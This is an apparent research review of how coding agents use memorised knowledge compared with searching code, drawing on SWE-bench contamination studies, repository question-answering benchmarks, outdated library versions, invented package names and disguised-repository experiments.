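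OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it recommended as a replacement. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

### A parameter from the release notes

Results from ordinary test runs first made OpenAI suspicious. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, `django__django-14725`, concerns groups of web forms that edit database records. The issue asks for a way to stop these forms from creating new records. The tests expect a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for.

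As with `get_annotation`, searching the clone wouldn't help, because the name first appears in the fix. GPT-5.2 named the parameter anyway. According to OpenAI, its reasoning showed knowledge of Django's release notes and included the line "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI credits the model with correctly identifying version 4.1, although that line gives 4.1 as only one of two possibilities. GPT-5.2 also inferred that the clone was a development version of Django 4.1 from before the parameter existed, and predicted that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour.

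Here GPT-5.2 did use its memory while working on a task, and that memory supplied information that even a perfect search could not. But it didn't need to have seen SWE-bench to do this. Release notes are ordinary documentation that a developer would want a model to learn. Even if a company removed every copy of the benchmark from its training data, its model could still learn about `edit_only`.

This kind of advantage disappears when the bug is new, because nobody has written the release notes yet. It can still help someone using an old version of a library. A developer on Django 4.0 who wanted this feature would benefit from knowing that version 4.1 has it, and an agent that read only the 4.0 source code couldn't tell them.

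### Reciting a fix and using it

A model that can recite a fix when asked might still work the problem out when it has to solve it. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tried to tell recall from reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same task in five separate sessions. The idea is that a memorised patch should come out the same every time, while reasoning should produce some variety.

The test covered nine Verified tasks, including OpenAI's three examples. On the two Django bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five identical patches, each within about six seconds and without any analysis. They closely matched the developers' fixes and passed the tests, though the model hadn't seen the repository. On the Astropy task, it analysed the problem first and wrote varied patches that looked little like the developers' fix. This fits the reading of OpenAI's Astropy example above, although OpenAI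 tested the previous version of the model. A model can know the old code without knowing how the developers changed it.

Song combines the results into a contamination score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the reference patch + 0.3 × (1 − diversity) + 0.2 × (1 − variation in similarity)

Diversity is the average difference between the model's patches, and the last term measures how much their similarity to the reference patch varies. Song counts scores of 0.6 or more as contaminated and reports "perfect separation" between contaminated tasks and genuine reasoning. But Song used the same scores to settle which group each task belonged in, so the groups could hardly have overlapped. Song first suspected the Astropy task of contamination, then moved it to the genuine group because of its low score, and moved another task the other way.

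The Django results may also have a simpler explanation. Both fixes are a line or two long, so there aren't many ways to write them, and Augustin's full report marks where the check belongs. Any capable model might write the same patch five times after reading it. Solutions in the issue text are a wider problem with SWE-bench. Song cites an earlier manual review in which about a third of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution.

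Anthropic has tried to account for this problem in its own scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes an automated check that compares each of the model's patches with the reference patch. A Claude model estimates how likely it is that the patch was memorised, based on signs such as identical code or distinctive comments, and discounts any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. According to *Section 6*, from the same set of notes, the model's SWE-bench results held up after Anthropic removed the tasks with suspected memorisation, whatever threshold it used.

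That is decent evidence that the newest models don't succeed mostly by reciting patches. But the check only covers the finished patch. If a model remembered which file to open, went to it without searching and wrote the fix in its own words, the check would miss it.

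## How much better are answers when the agent reads the code?

Early SWE-bench scores rose once agents could search a repository for themselves, from 1.96% for Claude 2 in 2023 to 12.5% for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Searching doesn't explain the whole increase, because GPT-4 Turbo was a different model and SWE-agent also let it run code and revise its patch in response to errors. Claude 2 scored below 5% even when given the correct files, so a better choice of files would not have closed the gap.

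Some agents also used git, the program that manages a project's history, to look up the developers' later fix in the clone. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting only the history after the issue, so an agent can still see how the code developed before it. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) deleted the whole history from the copies used for its main test.

A fairer way to measure the value of reading code is to ask one model the same questions with and without the repository. The clearest comparisons of this kind use questions about how code works instead of bugs to fix. Explaining code's behaviour is a large part of diagnosis, but a test suite can't check an explanation, so the researchers need a judge to assess the answers.

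### 260 questions, with and without tools

*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 260 questions about 26 Python projects. In direct answering, the model had one turn and no access to the repository. When given access, it could search for keywords, view files and folders, and run read-only commands, for up to 25 turns with a context window of 32,000 tokens.

GPT-5 acted as the judge. It compared each answer with a reference answer and gave five scores from 1 to 10:

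- **correctness**, for whether the facts are right;
- **completeness**, for how many of the reference answer's key points it covers;
- **relevance**, for whether it keeps to the question;
- **clarity**, for how easy it is to understand;
- **reasoning**, for whether the argument is logical and well organised.

The total can range from 5 to 50. GPT-5 scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

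| Model | Direct answering | With search tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.69 | 40.67 | +12.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.48 | 39.46 | +13.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.55 | 38.69 | +11.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.74 | 38.47 | +9.73 |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 25.44 | 37.30 | +11.86 |
| GPT-4o | 26.58 | 33.08 | +6.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.91 | 32.08 | +4.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.61 | 30.03 | +3.42 |
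| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.32 | 23.73 | −0.59 |

Without tools, all nine models scored between 24 and 29. With tools, they ranged from 24 to 41, so on these questions the models differed much more in how well they searched than in what they could answer from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most tool calls, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to it with fewer. Lyu and colleagues attribute the low scores of GPT-4o and Llama to weak tool use. With tools, Llama's answers became slightly more correct (from 2.34 to 2.84), but their clarity score fell by more than a point.

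Training can make a model better at searching without adding to what it remembers. Qwen3-8B was trained on 1,464 practice questions, first by imitating Claude Sonnet 4.5's searches and then by being rewarded for good answers. Its score with tools rose from 30.03 to 35.39, while its score without them fell from 26.61 to 24.34.

### Which parts of the answers improved

The five scores differ widely, which the totals don't show. In each cell of this table, the first number is for direct answering and the second is for answering with tools.

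| Score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.34 → 7.34 | 3.42 → 6.86 |
| Completeness | 2.74 → 7.36 | 2.38 → 5.90 |
| Reasoning | 4.84 → 8.06 | 4.68 → 7.68 |
| Relevance | 8.65 → 8.88 | 9.02 → 8.89 |
| Clarity | 8.12 → 9.03 | 9.23 → 9.13 |

Correctness roughly doubled for both models, and completeness more than doubled. Relevance and clarity were already high and hardly changed. In GPT-5's scoring guide, a 2 or 3 for correctness means an answer has many errors and misleads the reader or fails to convey the key information. An 8 or 9 for clarity means it is mostly fluent and clear. The typical answer from memory roughly fit both descriptions, so a developer couldn't have told from the writing whether the model had read the code.

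An agent with tools can also write a clear answer that is wrong. One question was how test coverage data from dwave-cloud-client, a library for using D-Wave's quantum computers, reaches an outside reporting service. The answer is in `.travis.yml`, where one line runs the tests and a later line runs `coveralls`, which sends off the results. GPT-4o focused on the configuration file for a different service and reported finding no such command in the repository. GPT-5 gave this answer 8 for clarity and 2 for correctness.

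Searching did not make the answers fully reliable. The best model averaged 7.34 for correctness, just above the scores of 6 and 7 that the scoring guide labels "partially correct".

### Does the choice of questions explain the gap?

The selection of questions favours searching. Lyu and colleagues wanted questions that require reading the code, so they removed those that models could answer well without it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first answered the candidate questions from memory. Because some models score higher than others overall, the researchers measured each score against that model's own average:

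relative score = (model's score on the question − model's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the model's scores

difficulty = −(sum of the relative scores ÷ number of models)

Suppose the three models score 1.5, 1 and 0.5 standard deviations above their averages on a question. Its difficulty is then −1, which marks it as easy to answer from memory. The researchers dropped questions like this.

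This filter widens the gap by design. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which weren't used in the filter, still gained about 10 and 11 points, so the gap isn't just a result of picking questions on which three particular models happened to do badly. Models learn from much the same public text, though, and a question that three of them can't answer from memory is probably hard for a fourth. The 13-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore best read as the value of searching when memory is not enough, and it doesn't measure how often that happens.

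The projects are less obscure than the researchers' term "long-tail" suggests. They include Pillow, numba and yt-dlp, as well as three projects that are also in SWE-bench (seaborn, sphinx and xarray). The gap could be wider on code that models have never seen.

The reference answers are another possible source of bias. Claude Code explored each repository and drafted the answers, then human annotators explored the code themselves and corrected the drafts. In one published example, the question is where web3.py, an Ethereum blockchain library, implements the check that produces the error "AF_UNIX path too long". The final reference answer is Claude Code's draft with two ranges of line numbers changed. If many of the others stayed this close to the draft, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had an advantage, because it would tend to look in the same places as Claude Code and treat the same points as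 important. That makes Claude's small lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro doubtful, but it can't explain why Gemini gained even more from the tools.

The web3.py answer also contains a mistake that the reviewers missed. It correctly says that web3.py has no such check, but wrongly attributes the error to the operating system. The error comes from Python's socket module, which checks the path's length before contacting the operating system. That module isn't in web3.py's repository, so a model would be more likely to know this from training than to find it in the clone. A model that correctly identified the source could lose marks for contradicting the web3.py answer.

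Finally, Lyu and colleagues require answers to cite files and line numbers. A model without the code is unlikely to know which line a function starts on in a particular version, so it may lose marks even when its explanation is sound. How many is unclear, because the reference answers contain many line numbers but the published instructions to GPT-5 don't mention them.

### The earlier test on famous projects

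SWE-QA-Pro takes its name and scoring method from *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark that did not filter its questions. SWE-QA has 576 questions about 12 Python projects, nearly all of which come from SWE-bench. Its agent could list a project's files, read them and query an embedding index, for up to five rounds.

Lyu and colleagues describe the gap in earlier tests like this one as often marginal. Here, four of the six models, including GPT-4o, also made marginal gains of 2.3 to 3.5 points out of 50. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 38.18 to 47.82, and DeepSeek V3 from 34.38 to 42.70. Reading the code recovered more than four-fifths of the 11.8 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been missing.

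Three software engineers from outside the research team also scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to a quarter of the questions, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their average score rose from 34.92 for direct answering to 45.51 for the agent, a slightly larger gain than in GPT-5's scores.

On these famous projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers from memory were mostly right but left a lot out. Without any code, it scored 7.52 for correctness and only 5.36 for completeness, which the agent raised to 9.22. GPT-4o, the only model in both tests, scored 36.08 for direct answering on SWE-QA and 26.58 on SWE-QA-Pro. The drop could come from less familiar projects, the filter or the stricter instructions that Lyu and colleagues gave the judge, but we can't separate these causes using the two papers.

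Claude 3.7 Sonnet got most of the benefit when a separate program searched the code for it. It scored 45.28 when the program retrieved relevant functions from an index and put them in the prompt. Searching as an agent added another 2.5 points, mainly because the agent followed connections between files. For example, one question asked how the code checker sqlfluff lets users add their own rules. One of the retrieval programs found only a function called `get_rules()`, while the agent started from the same function and traced it to the library that manages sqlfluff's plugins.

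Peng and colleagues argue that the large gain from retrieval means contamination had little effect, because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well without the code. This doesn't follow. A model can remember part of an answer and still gain from reading the rest, and a score of 38 out of 50 with no code at all suggests that this is what happened. (Names in the code matter too: when Chen and colleagues replaced the projects' own names, agents had to do more work to answer SWE-QA's questions.)

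### Newer models on the same projects

By 2026, models had become much better at searching but still couldn't answer most detailed questions about famous projects from memory. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 528 questions about ten of SWE-bench's projects. GPT-5.4 graded each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity (whether it names particular files and functions), and the researchers combined these grades into a score between 0 and 1.

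| Model | No repository | Code without documentation | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

For the middle column, the researchers removed all comments and documentation so that the models had to work from the code itself. Restoring the documentation made almost no difference on average, as intended, because the researchers had written these questions to be answerable from code.

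On the 528 questions about code, the average gain from reading the code was 0.36. The paper's abstract gives a smaller gain of 0.23, which comes from a separate set of 100 questions based on the documentation. Answering from memory, the models scored 0.629 on the documentation questions and 0.500 on the code questions, which suggests that they remember what a project's documentation explains better than how its code works. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 seemed to know about `edit_only` from Django's release notes.

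Naming specific files is no better evidence than clear writing that a model has read the code. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered the documentation questions without any repository, it named files and functions readily enough to score 4.05 out of 5 for specificity, but it scored only 3.05 for accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the reference answers, using the same search tools as the tested agents, and no human checked them. An automated check found at least minor discrepancies with the documentation in 61.6% of the answers. These are weaknesses, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no part in writing the answers, scored just as well when it had access to the code.

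Models do better from memory when somebody has already answered the question in public. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions about repositories from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers told models to ignore their internal knowledge, and some answers repeated the accepted solution almost word for word. One sign of copying was the phrase "Stateful Behaviour" in an answer about the testing tool WireMock, though WireMock's own documentation uses that name for the feature. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model can't stop using its memory on request, and the instruction may discourage it from using general programming knowledge that it needs.

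### Which questions stayed hard?

SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro divide questions into the same four types but report opposite results on which are hardest. The first two columns of scores below are for agents with search tools, out of 50. The last column is the average score, out of 1, for the four models in *Code-QA-Bench* without access to a repository.

| Type of question | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-QA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-QA-Pro | From memory, *Code-QA-Bench* |
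|---|---|---|---|
| What | 48.11 | 39.27 | 0.484 |
| Why | 49.44 | 38.72 | 0.536 |
| Where | 46.86 | 42.84 | 0.479 |
| How | 47.23 | 40.86 | 0.500 |

"Why" questions were the easiest in SWE-QA and the hardest in SWE-QA-Pro. This is probably due in part to SWE-QA-Pro's filter, which removed questions that models could answer from memory. When models answer from memory, they do best on "why" questions, so the filter would remove the easier ones. The agent in SWE-QA-Pro also had more turns and a keyword search, which both help with finding where something is.

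The remaining "why" questions can require diagnosis. One asks why the compiler for Hy, a programming language that runs on Python, creates unnecessary temporary variables for nested conditions. Claude Code's draft attributed this to the language's general design. The human reviewers traced it to a specific check in the compiler, which can reuse these variables only when it finds the symbol `if*`, while Hy's `cond` command produces an ordinary `if`. Claude Code had cited the function that contains this check but missed what the check meant.

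Some kinds of fault also seem harder than others. With tools, the five large commercial models in SWE-QA-Pro averaged 41.2 on questions about type and attribute errors, which usually produce a clear message, and 32.7 on questions about threads, memory and timeouts, where the behaviour depends on what happens while the program runs. The first group has only seven questions and the second only five, so this is only weak evidence.

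A larger test, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It includes 124 questions that agents often can't answer just by reading the code, because they have to set up the software and watch it run. GPT-5.4 passed 40.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 40.3%, each in its maker's own harness. The marking is strict, since an answer has to satisfy every item on a list that averages 10.5 items. An agent that met each item 92% of the time, independently of the others, would still pass only about 42% of the questions.

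The Claude models' failed answers most often lacked evidence from running the program. This accounted for 46% of the items they missed. GPT models usually ran experiments but left out part of what the question required. For one question, the agents had to explain why SimpleLogin, a service that hides users' email addresses, sometimes sends replies to the wrong person. The database allows two contacts to share a reply address, and the code takes the first match. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two such contacts, sent four test replies and showed that one reached the wrong user. It failed because it never tested a reply that matched no contact. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and did not reproduce the fault.

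## What happens when the code is newer than the model, or private?

Django, scikit-learn and most of the other projects in the tests so far were public for years before the models were trained, so the models could learn them. Memory is less reliable for much of the code that programmers work with. A library may have changed after the model's training cutoff, so the model has learned only the old version. It may have changed several times before the cutoff, and the model can mix up the versions, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's login code. Or a company may never have published the code, so the model has learned nothing about it.

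Searching a clone only partly solves this, because a clone contains the project's own code but usually not the libraries it depends on.

### A call that went out of date

seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. Its `violinplot` function draws a smoothed outline of some data, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how smooth the outline is. Older versions of seaborn had one parameter for this, `bw`. Version 0.13.0 replaced it with two, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

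Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked models for a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote the old call:

```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The right call for that version is:

```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The old call doesn't crash in seaborn 0.13.0, which still accepts `bw`, prints a warning and treats the value as `bw_method`, so the rejection came from the benchmark's own test. But the chart comes out differently, because `bw_method=1.5` sets the bandwidth factor directly, while `bw_adjust=1.5` multiplies the factor seaborn would have chosen. A developer who ignores warnings could easily miss this.

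### How often do models get the version wrong?

*GitChameleon 2.0* has 328 problems about 26 Python libraries, up from 116 in the original *GitChameleon* (2024). Each problem names a library version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, before the training cutoffs of most of the models, so the main difficulty is telling versions apart.

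The largest models solved only about half of the problems from memory. The table shows how three of these models did with two kinds of help.

| Model | From memory | With retrieved documentation | After seeing a test fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |

For the middle column, a program searched a database of 536 documents that the researchers had collected specifically for these problems. It found only about half of the relevant ones, so better retrieval might have helped more. For the last column, the model saw the error from a simple test and could correct its code. This helped more than documentation did, although an error message can contain the answer, as in the seaborn problem, where it includes the names of both new parameters.

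Newer models do better, at least on ordinary code. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. It compared functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that were changed, added or removed. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on the unchanged functions and 86.4 on the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. These gaps are modest compared with the failures on *GitChameleon 2.0*, where every problem involves a change that breaks old code.

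One of the tasks was to fill in a missing call in real code from GitHub. Telling the models which version the project used made no difference to their accuracy, but describing what the missing function should do raised it by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models benefit from documentation but not from version numbers. However, the description mostly identified which function to look for, so the result is weak evidence that reading the right documentation would stop a model from using an outdated call.

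*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of most of the models tested. When the models received only a short note about the change, 42.55% of their code ran. With the full documentation as well, 66.36% ran. Both figures leave out code that ignored the change, so the share of all attempts that worked was lower. Asking the models to reason first or check their own work raised the share of code that ran by another 11 points. The 11 models were old or small, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, and current models probably follow documentation better.

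An agent could look up every function before using it, but it would rarely do so. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents consult documentation only when they notice a gap in their knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs doesn't reveal one. They didn't test any agents, but the seaborn example shows how an outdated call could go unnoticed.

### Packages that do not exist

Sometimes a model recommends a package that has never existed. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. Churilov later checked the package names in their answers against the live registries for Python and JavaScript:

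invention rate = (mentions of packages that did not exist ÷ all mentions of packages) × 100

The rate ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4 mini. An earlier study with the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The commercial models had therefore hardly improved, and the one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them at 4.80%.

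How often models invent packages also depends on the type of prompt. In Raj and Sahu's *Names Can Hurt* (2026), models running on a programmer's own computer did so at rates of 0–10% on routine coding, but 40–73% on prompts designed to provoke the error.

Invented package names are a security risk because anyone can register them. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of all of them. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, so checking that a package exists doesn't show that it's safe.

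An installer may also fetch a public package instead of a company's private one if the two have the same name. An agent can avoid many of these mistakes by checking the project's list of dependencies before it installs anything. Churilov's rates come from models tested without search tools, so they don't apply directly to agents that make such checks.

### Reading the installed version

The best source on a library's behaviour is the code of the version that the project uses. In Python it is often already on the disk, because installing a package normally copies its source into a folder called `site-packages`. An agent unsure about `violinplot` could run:

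```
$ grep -n "bw" "$(python -c 'import seaborn; print(seaborn.__path__[0])')/categorical.py"
```

In seaborn 0.13.0, the results include the function's parameter list, where `bw_adjust` has a default of 1 and the old parameter appears as `bw=deprecated`. The agent can therefore answer the question without remembering anything about seaborn.

However, some Python packages contain compiled code, and many JavaScript packages ship in a processed form that is hard to read. ripgrep also skips files that git is set to ignore, which usually include those in `node_modules`, the folder for installed JavaScript packages. An agent has to search that folder deliberately.

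The tool opensrc fetches readable source code for agents. According to Pkg Stats' *opensrc*, it looks up a package in its registry, clones the code at the right version tag and stores it on the user's computer. For JavaScript packages, it can detect the installed version from the project's lockfile, which records exact versions, according to SourcePulse's *opensrc*.

Next.js, a framework for building websites, takes a similar approach with its documentation. Since version 16.2, Next.js has included a copy that matches the installed version, so an agent can read it offline. Since version 16.3, it has also added a note to the project's `AGENTS.md`, a file that many agents read when they start. The note warns that the framework's interfaces and conventions "may all differ from your training data" and tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code.

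Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, tested several ways of providing this documentation, using features too new for the models to know. The results are in Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation it could choose to open | 53% |
| The same, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

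In the second row, the agent never opened the documentation in 56% of cases, which supports the argument that agents often don't realise when they need to look something up. Vercel also found that telling the agent to explore the project first worked better than telling it to read the documentation first. With the latter instruction, the agent sometimes missed changes that the project itself needed.

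The test was small, as Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks but the pass rates all fit a set of 19. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports a later run from March 2026, which covers 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks. Their average success rate rose from 64% to 88% with the bundled documentation, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%. Next.js describes the score with documentation as counting "additional" tasks that passed, so it may leave out any tasks on which the documentation made results worse.

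A vendor ran these tests, using documentation for its own product. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of dependency source code, even though source code should help more with diagnosis because documentation rarely covers a library's bugs.

### Fetching documentation from the web

Web search can find bug reports, discussions and fixes from later versions, none of which come with an installed package. Next.js also has web pages about individual error messages that are not in its bundled documentation. But a web page may describe the wrong version, and the agent has to notice this itself.

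Misra and colleagues also tried agents with web search on *GitChameleon 2.0*. Without the ability to run code, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved between 44.1% and 46.5% of the problems, depending on the search service, compared with 45.1% from memory. GPT-4o did much worse as a searching agent than from memory, solving 23.9–33.5% compared with 49.1%. A drop that large may have more to do with the agent program than with the search results. When the agents could also run code, most scores rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result went from 44.1% to 55.3%.

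On this benchmark, the documents the researchers selected helped more reliably than the open web. That favours local documentation for the matching version, but none of the experiments here compares a local copy with web search using the same agent and tasks.

### Bugs that no model has seen

SWE-rebench, the source of the 2025 issues in Prathifkumar and colleagues' experiment, adds tasks every month so that models can be tested on issues that weren't in their training data. Whether a task is new depends on the model's training cutoff. An issue from September 2025 was new to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its fix may well be in the training data of Claude Fable 5.2, which has a cutoff of June 2026. A SWE-rebench score is therefore hard to interpret without the task dates and the model's cutoff.

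SWE-bench Pro relies partly on secrecy instead. It has a public set of tasks, a held-out set and a commercial set from companies' private code. The public set is the easiest for outsiders to check and for models to memorise. The commercial set is the closest to a company using an agent on its own code, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks for mistakes.

Agents generally score lower on these newer benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. It is tempting to read the difference as the part of the Verified score that came from memory, but the tasks are also harder. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, compare the average size of the developers' fixes:

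| Benchmark | Projects | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 1.3 | 11.6 |
| SWE-bench-Live | 223 | 2.7 | 65.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 41 | 4.1 | 107.4 |

A typical fix in SWE-bench Pro is about nine times as long as one in SWE-bench Verified and changes three times as many files, so an agent with no memory of either benchmark would still do worse on Pro. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, researchers would have to compare tasks of similar size and difficulty from before and after a model's training cutoff.

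Faulty tests complicate the comparison further. A model can sometimes pass them from memory, as with Django's `edit_only`, but it can't do this on a new task. Any drop in scores on new tasks could therefore come partly from bad tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and acknowledges that it is "not perfect", but didn't report an audit of its tests like the one that found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified's tests.

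Tests taken from developers' own changes tend to have such flaws on newer tasks too. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks built from recent changes that each span at least two repositories. Some of the original tests required a particular private function name or exact wording in an error message. One test for TensorDict, a library for handling data in PyTorch, would have failed a correct solution whose error message didn't contain "generator must be". After the researchers removed such requirements by hand, the best of seven agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 42.5% of the tasks.

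The clone matters even more for private code, because neither the model's memory nor the public web contains the project. General knowledge still helps, since a private Django site will probably follow Django's file-naming conventions and calls Django's public functions. The agent has to learn the company's own code by searching, but it can still go wrong by misremembering the libraries that code uses.

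### When the answer is outside the clone

*BeyondSWE* tests agents on tasks that need information from outside the repository. Its 500 tasks come from 246 repositories and fall into four groups. The agent has to fix bugs that involve another project's code, fix bugs that require scientific knowledge, update a project after one of its dependencies has changed, or build a whole project from a written specification.

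The researchers ran eight models with the same agent program, OpenHands, with and without web search. They blocked access to the project's own pages online and deleted later history from the cloned repository to stop the agents from finding the original fix. Separately, they ran GPT-5.4 in Codex with its default instructions and with instructions that encouraged it to search.

| Type of task | Tasks | Average change with web search, eight models | Codex, default → encouraged to search |
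|---|---|---|---|
| Bug involving another project | 200 | +1.3 points | 46.2% → 55.2% |
| Bug requiring scientific knowledge | 72 | +3.4 points | 41.7% → 61.1% |
| Update for a changed dependency | 178 | +1.3 points | 44.4% → 48.6% |
| Project built from a specification | 50 | +0.6 points | 61.6% → 61.7% |

(The last row gives the share of tests passed, and the others give the share of tasks resolved.)

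Web search helped most with scientific knowledge, which is widely available online and doesn't depend much on library versions. It made little difference when agents built a project from a specification, which already describes what the software should do. Across all 32 combinations of model and task type, scores improved in 20 and fell in about ten. Codex's gain of 19 points is large, but that group had only 72 tasks, so it amounts to 14 more successes. Codex made about 2.8 times as many web searches when encouraged to search, so it had often not searched before even though it could.

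More searching didn't reliably produce better results. Chen, Meng and colleagues describe three cases in which it led agents astray:

- **Too little detail.** An agent working on Siphon, a library for downloading weather data, needed to know how a remote service handled its requests. It looked for the service's source code but found a help page, which said that "just a timestamp" was enough. The agent followed this literally and missed special cases that the source code would have shown.
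- **The wrong version.** A project called behave-django used an old version of Django. The agent assumed a newer one, searched for information about it and changed a method in a way that broke the tests. It could have found the installed version on its own disk.
- **The wrong subject.** An agent searched for how a tool called repo-review groups its checks into "families". The first result was relevant, but others were about architecture software and legal documents. The agent fell back on a generic way of registering a plugin, which registered it twice.

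The behave-django agent should have searched locally before it searched the web. The Siphon agent was right to look outside the local code, but cloning the service's code would have been more useful than reading its help page.

*WideSWE* gives some indication of whether having related repositories on disk helps. Wang and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol 89 of their tasks in two setups, one where it worked on all the repositories together and one where it worked separately on each repository that needed changes. It completed 36 tasks in the combined setup and 32 in the separate one, and the combined setup used about a third as many model requests. The combined setup did better on new features, completing 26 of 60 compared with 19, but slightly worse on bug fixes, completing 10 of 29 compared with 13.

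When the agent had all the repositories available at once, it sometimes used one as a guide to how another should behave, but it also sometimes overlooked one that needed fixing. Working on each repository separately took away that guidance. It also removed the risk of overlooking a repository, because the researchers had already chosen the right ones.

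## Does familiarity with a codebase still help an agent that can search it?

Researchers can measure how much familiarity helps by disguising a well-known project. The bug and the tests stay the same, and an agent can search the disguised copy as freely as the original, but the code no longer matches what the model memorised. Chen and colleagues did this to SWE-bench Verified with a system called SchrodingerRepo.

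### Disguising a repository

SchrodingerRepo makes four kinds of change, which the researchers tested both separately and together:

1. **Reworded issue.** A language model paraphrases the issue and drops details that aren't needed, which can include names from the code. A second model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. **New names.** The project's own files, classes, functions and other symbols get different names.
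3. **Reordered definitions.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file.
4. **Rewritten code.** A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The new names come from a dictionary that the researchers build in advance. A program collects the names that belong to the project, leaving out those from Python itself and from other libraries. It then splits each name into words and assigns each word a substitute. For example, "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", so the agent sees Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a database query, as `LedgerSuite`. "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in other names, so related names still look related.

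The code on disk keeps its original names, and a translator between the agent and the repository converts names in both directions. If the agent runs `grep -rn "class LedgerSuite"`, the translator searches the real files for `class QuerySet` instead, then swaps the names in the output before returning it to the agent. A faulty renaming therefore can't break the program, and the agent's patch can go through the usual tests.

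Reordering and rewriting do change the files. The researchers ran the tests on each altered repository and kept it only if the features that worked before still worked and the bug was still there. To save computing time, they altered only files that the reference patch changes. Their results for these two changes may therefore understate the effect of altering a whole repository.

### The effect on resolve rates

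Four models worked on the tasks using mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 250 actions per task. Each model attempted each task under three disguises, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Model | Original | All four changes | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
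| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

(Gemini attempted only 300 of the 500 tasks, which the researchers chose because they showed the strongest signs that models remembered them.)

Every model did worse with the names and layout changed, but each still resolved at least about three-quarters as many tasks as before. Most of their success on Verified therefore doesn't depend on recognising the original names and layout. Models may still draw on some memory after these changes, since they might recognise Django from the way its parts fit together.

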